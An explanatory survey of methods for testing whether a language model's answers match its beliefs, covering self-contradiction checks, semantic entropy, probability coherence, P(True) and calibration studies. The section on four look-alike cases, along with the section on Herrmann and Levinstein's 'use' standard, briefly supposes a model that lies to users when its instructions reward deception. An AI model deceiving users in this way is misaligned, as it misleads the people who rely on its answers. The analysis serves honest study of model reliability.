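# What a language model says and what it believes: how to check, and whether its own report can be trusted

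## Generated text, belief and self-report

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. A model may produce a statement and then reject the same statement when asked whether it is true, so its answer to a question may not be its view of the matter, though people usually take it that way. In September 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a measure of how often models contradict themselves in this way. Even GPT-4 was consistent only about 76% of the time.

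In this old example, ChatGPT generated the correct answer to a trivial sum but judged that answer to be wrong. Anyone who relied on the model to check its own work would have thrown away a correct answer.

A generated statement is a sentence the model produces when answering or writing, before anyone asks whether it is true. A self-report is the model's answer when asked whether a statement is true, how sure it is, or what it believes. The same model acts as a generator when it produces an answer and as a validator when it judges one.

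### How a model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that mix in information from earlier tokens, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

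Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At T = 1 the program draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the program picks the less likely one in about one run out of five. Halving the temperature cuts that to about 6%, and near zero the program almost always picks the more likely token. After each draw, the program appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again, so a token picked by chance becomes part of the text the model continues, just like the user's question.

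ChatGPT therefore calculated its two answers separately, and no step of the procedure compares the results. One prompt was an open question, so the likely next tokens were numbers, while the other already contained "15", so the likely next tokens were "True" and "False".

Training does not supply the missing step either. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes its two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model the start of a passage and adjusts its parameters slightly so that the actual next token becomes more probable. The developer does this with novels, jokes and errors as well as facts. In post-training, a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters see only the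 answers, so they can't tell whether the model would stand by an answer on a second prompt. Developers can add a check for this, but the basic method does not include one.

Nothing in the procedure makes the two calculations agree, so any agreement has to come from what the model has learned. The model uses the same parameters for both, and if it had learned arithmetic well, it would get both right.

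### Four cases that look alike

Suppose a model says that Bruce Willis's real first name is John, when it is Walter (the question is one of Li and colleagues' examples). If this is an honest mistake, the model favours "John" however anyone phrases the question, and would also enter "John" on a form asking for his real first name.

The model's answer may instead be a guess. If asked again, the model might say David, then Walter, with no settled belief behind any of these answers. A guess can sound exactly as confident as a mistaken belief, because answers in the training text are normally fluent declarative sentences.

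A lie is a statement the model makes while believing it false. A model would plausibly be lying if it picked "Walter" in every neutral setting and told a user "John" only when its instructions rewarded fooling the user. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deception requires knowingly misleading another, so calling a model deceptive means nothing until someone can say what the model believes.

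The remaining possibility is role-play. Li and colleagues prompt the model for one correct answer and one misleading answer, so a model that offers "John" as the misleading one has followed instructions. The same is true of a model that writes dialogue for a confused witness in a novel. Role-play differs from lying because whoever set the task knows that the model's words are not meant as a sincere claim.

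The distinction is less firm than it sounds, because a chatbot is itself partly a performance. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan explains how this works in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). On its own, a model only continues text, so the developer puts a hidden preface before the user's question. The preface introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and the model continues it. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) goes further and compares learning from a chatbot to learning from fiction.

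All four cases put the same seven words on the screen. To tell them apart, we have to ask the question repeatedly, look at decisions that depend on the answer, or examine the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

### Where to look for a belief

One definition that makes few assumptions is that a model's belief about a claim is whatever state of the model best explains its judgements and decisions about that claim across many prompts. This definition implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't specify how to find the state. Researchers have tried to find it by asking the model, observing its decisions, and reading its activations.

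The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann think that asking a language model whether a claim is true is easy but not enough to establish what it believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they write that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not look up a record of its own information and report it; it only has to answer in a way that accords with its training. They also worry that everything in the prompt can affect the answer, including the fact that someone is asking, so no wording can reveal what the model "really" thinks independently of the conversation.

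The second approach considers a model's decisions as well as its verdict, and is supported by a philosophical view called interpretationism. According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder quote, this view holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. On this view, there is no further fact about what the system believes. For example, a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease if treating it as having that belief sufficiently predicts its diagnosis, its advice on testing and the bets it accepts.

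One attraction of the view that models have beliefs, desires and intentions is that it could explain how a model can use a new name for a new thing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend much of the rival picture of models as copying machines, arguing that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But they see a difficulty with new names, which have no earlier use to inherit meaning from.

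There is little behaviour from which to infer a language model's beliefs. Economists can elicit a person's degree of belief by paying for accurate forecasts. A forecaster who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7, 70 cents from announcing certainty, and less than 79 cents from any announcement other than 0.7. A model cannot collect the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. They doubt that anyone can recover stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred number per case predicted the strongest models' answers and decisions well, which counts against that doubt for recent models. They grant that a sceptic could accept all of those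 predictions and still decline to use the word "belief".

### Standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein's alternative relies on complete access to the model's internals, which nobody has with another person. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag to work out what to output. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Because a probe will nearly always find something, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for what it finds, each a matter of degree.

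*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. True beliefs can explain a model's success only if the model has some. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled, uncontroversial claims, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. A probe could be tracking any of these other properties instead of truth.

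*Coherence* means that the representation respects logic and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This can be checked without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence is far too weak a standard on its own, though. Take any property P, such as "commonly believed". The probability that a sentence is both true and P and the probability that it is false or not P add up to 1, just as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. So a representation of "true and commonly believed" passes this check as well as a representation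 of truth does.

*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is pragmatic. A model might track truth differently for each topic and still have beliefs in some sense. But it would not have a single belief-like representation, and researchers could not decode its opinion on a question whose answer they did not already know.

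*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in choosing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the test with a model that must advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the advice changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation functioned as a belief. In general the test is harder, because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims, and a model that aims to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one would.

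If no representation in a model comes close to meeting these standards, Herrmann and Levinstein would conclude that talk of its beliefs is probably not very useful. That conclusion seems premature if interpretationism is right, since good predictions would then be enough, whatever the model's internal structure. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a representation could also meet the standards and still not be a belief, because it might be mere acceptance. For example, a hiker may treat ice as thin to be safe without believing it is thin. Because acceptance changes with the stakes and belief with the evidence, telling them apart requires varying both and seeing what changes. Current probes are too coarse to do that, so even someone who prefers to look inside the model will also need behavioural evidence.

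### Shanahan's objection and the reply

All of this assumes that a language model can sensibly be said to have beliefs, which Shanahan disputed in 2022 for the model itself. He gives three prompts with their expected continuations: "The first person to walk on the Moon was" ("Neil Armstrong"), "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" ("the Shire"), and "Twinkle twinkle" ("little star"). To a reader, the first states a fact about the world, the second states a fact about an invented world, and the third hardly states anything. The model does the same thing in all three cases, which is to supply likely words. On his account, a model that has learned to put "Burundi" after a phrase about Rwanda's southern neighbour has learned something about words, but doesn't thereby know the geographical fact. Containing the fact isn't enough for belief either, since an encyclopedia contains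 it without believing it.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's objective with its method. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make the profit. Similarly, tracking the truth could be a good way to predict the next token. Whether a given model does so is largely an empirical question, and they allow that it could come out either way, since accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some settings.

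The reply works against Shanahan's strongest claim, that whatever mechanisms the model uses "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth", because nothing about the training objective rules out mechanisms that are. It mostly fails to answer his other argument, that the model has no contact with anything outside text against which to check its words. He made this argument the centre of his position in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), where he also disowned the reductive reading. His concern, he writes, is when the word "belief" is appropriate, and it applies most naturally to a creature that finds something out and changes what it does. A plain chatbot asked whether a nearby pot is full of water cannot go and look. Shanahan thinks the need for caution shrinks as systems take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. By that standard,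 an assistant that can look things up has a better claim to beliefs than the chatbots of 2022 had.

Philosophers have not settled whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the models satisfy key conditions from several leading theories of representation, while Friedman and Duede (May 2026) find no consensus on the question. Much of the practical work doesn't depend on the answer, because the working definition of belief requires only a state that explains judgements and decisions.

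### Whose belief it would be

Another question is what would hold the belief. It could be the weights, the fixed parameters that every copy of a model shares. It could be a single conversation, meaning the weights together with the text so far. Or it could be a persona, a character that the model can take up in many conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours something close to the conversation. He argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs".

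Whether we attribute beliefs to the weights or to a conversation affects what counts as a contradiction. If "15" and "False" came from separate conversations, the weights produced conflicting answers, but neither conversation contradicted itself. The difference is also measurable. Smolin and Wilder had copies of one model reason separately about the same case and then state probabilities. About half the variation in those probabilities was associated with which piece of reasoning a copy was continuing. Presumably, general knowledge belongs mostly to the weights, while a conclusion the model has just reached by reasoning belongs more to the conversation.

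### Three measures

Experiments on self-report use three numerical measures to study degrees of belief. One is *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 claims and 80 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A model can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time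 and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors.

*Log-odds* express a probability p on a scale without end points, as ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale, and 80%, or odds of four to one, is about 1.39. The scale is convenient near certainty, where a rise of only one percentage point, from 98% to 99%, halves the chance of being wrong.

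We can now ask how much the text a model generates differs from what it believes. We can also ask whether we can use the model's self-reports to measure that difference, given that they are generated text too.

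## Sampling repeatedly to find contradictions

The simplest way to check whether a model answers consistently is to ask it the same question several times, or in several wordings. The tester then groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how much they disagree. This doesn't require knowing the right answer or having access to the model's internals, so anyone can try it on a commercial chatbot, even with unsettled questions.

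Small choices in the procedure change what the test measures. If the tester repeats the question word for word, any disagreement between answers comes from the random sampling of tokens, and there will be little disagreement at a temperature near zero. If the tester rewords the question, the answers may also differ because of the wording. The model can also copy its earlier answers unless each question is asked in a new conversation.

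### Two sentences for the same place

Long answers are hard to compare because one biography of a person may cover her family and another her career. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having the model write the same sentence twice. In one example, ChatGPT was describing the computer scientist William T. Freeman and wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. A small extraction program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, then deleted the object. ChatGPT was given the text before that sentence again and told to write the next sentence so that it filled the gap in "He; was born; _". This time it wrote that he was born in 1960.

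To detect contradictions, a language model reads both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and concludes with yes or no. To trigger contradictions, a prompt with a gap for the model to fill worked much better than asking it to rephrase its sentence or continue the text. Rephrasing leaves too little room for the model to contradict itself, and continuing leaves so much room that the new sentence may be about something else.

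ChatGPT contradicted itself in this way on 17.7% of its sentences. That figure is dated, since it describes a model from 2023, and it counts contradictions that the test provoked. A reader of the original description would have seen only one birth date. The detector reached an F1 score of about 80%, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of real contradictions it caught.

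In the same study, both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so choosing one of them would not have given the right answer. Mündler and colleagues instead had a model delete the disputed detail, which in one example left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States". Online text could neither confirm nor refute the sentences in 35.2% of the contradictions, so comparing them caught errors that a web search would have missed.

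### Semantic entropy

Two samples can show that a model's answers disagree, but they give little indication of how much. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues drew ten samples to look for what they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

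Their program sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model, or a smaller one trained to recognise entailment, makes the comparison. A new answer that matches no existing cluster starts its own. The score is the entropy of the clusters:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of the answers in cluster k, and the natural logarithm gives the entropy in nats. Suppose a model answers the question about Bruce Willis's first name ten times, saying Walter six times, John three times and David once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90 nats. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 when all are identical to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all are different. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by that maximum to get a score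 between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 here.

This version uses only counts. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. The two versions performed about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic problems. The score predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether its own answer is true. Sorting by meaning therefore helped a good deal, but the score still misordered about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Some of those failures were unavoidable, because the test set included mistakes that a model makes every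 time.

Other errors come from how the program sorts answers into clusters. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate clusters and reported a probable confabulation, even though the answers were consistent. Whether the missing day and month matter depends on why someone is asking, which a fixed rule about entailment can't take into account.

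A tester can use repeated sampling to check a single statement instead of a question. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes 25 fresh answers and classifies each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The entropy of these labels alone doesn't show whether the answers support the claim, because it is 0 whether all 25 support it or all 25 contradict it.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

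Models can also contradict themselves in the probabilities they state. A tester can check these probabilities, as well as a model's internal representations, against Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard. The standard requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to 1. It also requires that a conjunction be no more probable than either of its parts, and that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to the probability of A. If a model's answers break these rules, they can't all come from one coherent set of degrees of belief.

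A standard way to measure incoherence is to treat the probabilities as prices for bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which an agent assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another when exactly one of the two must happen. Given these probabilities, the agent should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first outcome happens, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second does. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

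Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation add up to 1. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, such as whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the average error was 0.293 when they used the probability of "yes" as the next token, and 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers. In 196 pairs, the next-token probabilities amounted to rejecting both the claim and its negation.

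The two Qwen results also erred in opposite directions. The probabilities of a claim and its negation added up on average to about 0.74 when read from the tokens and about 1.05 when written out. Because the weights and questions were the same, at least part of the incoherence must come from how the tester extracts a number, and it would be rash to treat either number as the model's real degree of belief. These results don't hold for all models. Li, He and Li cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

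Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for the most profitable Dutch book in a set of forecasts. They showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a moderate fall, 0.3833 for a moderate rise, and 0.8167 for a moderate move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. Someone who bets a third of a unit on the fall, a third on the rise, and a third against a move in either direction makes 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

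The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is also the smallest margin by which someone could adjust the stated probabilities to make them all coherent. Across 15 models, its average ranged from 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in between. Incoherence increased when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly. GPT-OSS-120B's figure rose by 0.0024, more than its entire score on the basic questions. Sets of questions with tighter logical links also produced more incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

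Almost all of this incoherence disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 basic questions in one prompt. Filbry and colleagues found something similar with forecasts about politics, economics and entertainment. In separate chats, almost every model they tested broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability, which seems right, but lack a persistent common representation across chats. However, a model that has just written 0.6 for a claim can get 0.4 for its negation by subtraction, so coherence within a chat doesn't show that the 0.6 was more than a first guess.

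### Changing beliefs over time

A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent when it updates them on new evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. For example, if a claim has a 50% probability, and the evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability should rise to 75%. A tester can ask the model for its initial probability, how likely the evidence is in each case, and its new probability, then compare the new probability with the one Bayes' rule gives.

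Models follow Bayes' rule unevenly. Filbry and colleagues found that models diverged from it after a few pieces of evidence when they had to answer immediately, and that letting them reason first removed most of the divergence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that some ways of presenting evidence produce nearly Bayesian updates, while others seem to produce a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. They infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are partly wrong. This is plausible, because applying Bayes' rule exactly to bad assumptions gives a bad answer, and a rule of thumb may happen to correct for them, so a more coherent model may also be less accurate.

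An odder test provides no evidence at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question again and again in one sequence, with all its earlier answers still in view. Before each new answer they calculated the exact probability of every option. The answers are the model's own, so it learns nothing about the world from them, and its probabilities shouldn't move in any predictable direction. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*:

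E[θ_(n+k) | A_1, …, A_n] = θ_n

Here θ_n is the model's set of probabilities after n answers, A_1 to A_n are those answers, and E is the average over the ways the sequence could continue. The probabilities may change during a single run. Suppose a model gives option A 60%, and would move to 70% after answering A and to 45% after answering anything else. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 60%, which matches the starting probability. If the two figures were 80% and 50%, the average would be 68%, and the model should have given A 68% to begin with.

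*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) had already proposed the martingale test, and models failed it on artificial tasks. On ordinary commonsense questions, Kim and colleagues found that the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift.

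The experiment doesn't establish that the settled probabilities are the model's real belief and the early ones are noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They also suggest that the model settles because its own past answers provide information about how varied its answers are. If so, the stable state is partly a product of the procedure, and someone who asks the question once gets an answer from before the settling.

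### What a contradiction shows

When two statements contradict each other, logic guarantees only that at least one is false. Exactly one is false if one statement is the negation of the other, but both may be false if they are merely incompatible, like two different birth years for the same person. This holds only if the statements are about the same thing in the same sense, as the BSkyB example shows.

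It is much less certain what a contradiction shows about the model's beliefs, because random sampling can produce incompatible answers from a stable state. With the 80–20 split from the earlier example, two samples at a temperature of 1 will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, although the model's scores for the two answers never change. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief, but they can also come from a model whose uncertainty is stable.

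Repeating identical questions helps to separate real contradictions from random variation. Li, He and Li asked Jev every question twice and found that its violations of the negation rule were about five times as large as random variation would explain. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging its answers made it only slightly more coherent. Random variation therefore can't be the main cause of either model's contradictions.

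Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their prompts, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of these remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. If an irrelevant remark changes the model's forecast for a stock, that forecast probably doesn't reflect a belief about the stock.

Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that training alone would produce some sensitivity to the prompt, even in a model that learned its data perfectly. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim, and half from authors who deny it and tend to write in a different style. If 70% of the text in one style comes from authors who assert the claim, and 70% of the text in the other comes from authors who deny it, the best possible predictor will put 70% on the claim in the first style and 30%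 in the second. Both figures are exactly right as predictions about text, but they contradict each other as answers to a user, because the user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the contradiction.

These cases differ under the working definition of belief. An 80–20 split that persists when the question is reworded is a degree of belief. If the split reverses with the style of the question, the model may have a stable belief within each style but none that belongs to the weights as a whole. "No settled belief" seems the best description only when the answers shift with every trivial change. A single contradiction could occur in any of these cases. It could also come from role-play or a lie, if one of the prompts gave the model a reason to say something other than what it believes.

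Agreement between samples is even weaker evidence. If a model answers "John" to the question about Bruce Willis ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the correct answer, "Walter", every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't detect such cases, consistent lies or systematic failures of reasoning. The ten samples come from the same weights and training text, so they don't corroborate one another as independent sources would.

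The probability tests also can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Across their 15 models, the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but this correlation doesn't show that any particular forecast is accurate. Dragonevskiy measured close to zero incoherence in a model with 7 billion parameters, partly because the model was almost completely confident about most items. A model that assigns 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation passes the test whether or not the claim is true.

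## Asking the model whether its own answer is true

A tester can show a model one of its own answers and ask whether it is true, instead of comparing many answers. In principle this could catch a mistake the model makes every time, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the standard version of this check in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and called the resulting score P(True).

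### How P(True) works

The tester first asks the model an ordinary question, such as who the first president of the United States was, and samples an answer. The tester then writes a second prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends just before the verdict. The tester reads the probability of each option instead of letting the model pick one, because a single "true" wouldn't show how close the two probabilities were.

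The two probabilities usually add up to less than 1, since the model also gives some probability to other tokens. Suppose it puts 0.70 on "true", 0.20 on "false" and the remaining 0.10 on words like "probably". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common solution, which is to divide by the sum of the two:

P(True) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) ≈ 0.78

This step can hide how little probability the model gave to either word. A model that puts 0.07 on "true" and 0.02 on "false" also gets 0.78, although 91% of its probability went to something other than a verdict. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* therefore drops responses in which neither word is among the most likely tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) doesn't divide and uses the probability of the "True" option directly, which would be 0.70 in the first example. A tester who accepts answers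 above 0.75 would accept that answer only if the score is calculated with the division.

To estimate P(True), the model has to judge a claim about the world, such as whether George Washington was the first president. It could do that well without examining its own states.

### What the 2022 models could do

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, predicting missing words, mathematical word problems and programming. Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost every case. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. The difference grew with model size, which suggests that the models' ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them.

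Calibration depended heavily on the prompt. With a fixed, untuned prompt, the largest model clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. It gave almost all of its arithmetic answers a probability above 50% of being true. With 20 solved examples of the same task in the prompt, its probabilities became reasonably calibrated. The examples improved the AUROC much less, so they seem mostly to have taught the model how to use the probability scale.

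Showing the model several of its own samples also improved the scores, significantly on questions with short answers and less on code and word problems. In one example, the model was asked for the third president and shown five samples (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington), then asked whether "James Monroe" was correct. Including the samples makes P(True) partly a measure of consistency, because the prompt shows how often the model gave each answer.

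Almost all of these models were pretrained only, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with human feedback, calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it. On a question with two options, that temperature turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. The researchers warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

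### Predicting whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they could answer a question. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To make the training data, they drew 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1 and counted the correct ones. If 20 were right, the data included 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, so the best prediction was two thirds. P(IK) is closer to a probe than to an answer in words, because the prediction came from an extra output attached to the model.

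On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. The same trivia-trained predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on missing words. It was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and mostly underconfident. Training on every task except the word problems raised the AUROC for those problems to 0.75, so the benefit of training on varied questions partly transferred.

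P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training had used bare questions. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put the encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On word problems, incorrect hints also raised P(IK), but less than correct hints did.

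A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number could have a P(IK) of 0.75 just by picking a random integer from 1 to 100, because about three quarters of them are composite.

P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those only model B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. These differences of about six percentage points show that P(IK) contains a little information about the individual model.

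### Calibration in recent models

Tests of recent commercial models mostly use spoken confidence, a percentage the model writes out, because many companies don't give access to token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

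Harder questions usually differ from easier ones in subject matter too, so Michael and colleagues devised a test that changes only the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%.

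When answers were grouped by confidence, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on this test was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' smaller gap came from better confidence estimates. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training.

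ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, was last with 0.367.

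Good calibration on one test may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small audit in which Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% on questions about charts but got only 84.3% right. On the same questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% and got 97.1% right, while Fable 5 was just as accurate but stated 89.3%. The set had only 34 underlying questions, so the figures are imprecise, but they are a reason to measure calibration on the task at hand before relying on a model's percentages.

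### Choices in designing a check

Someone with access to a model's token probabilities must choose between using them to measure confidence and asking the model for a percentage. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier comparisons with mixed results. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while another found token probabilities better for less common questions. The paper adds that which method does better can depend on how a study measures the difference, even when the answers are identical.

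When asked for a percentage, models tend to state round numbers, which leaves many answers tied. Token probabilities are finer-grained, but they are hard to use after written reasoning. Once a model has written that the proposed answer is correct, "true" is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was. A percentage is therefore the more natural choice when the model reasons first.

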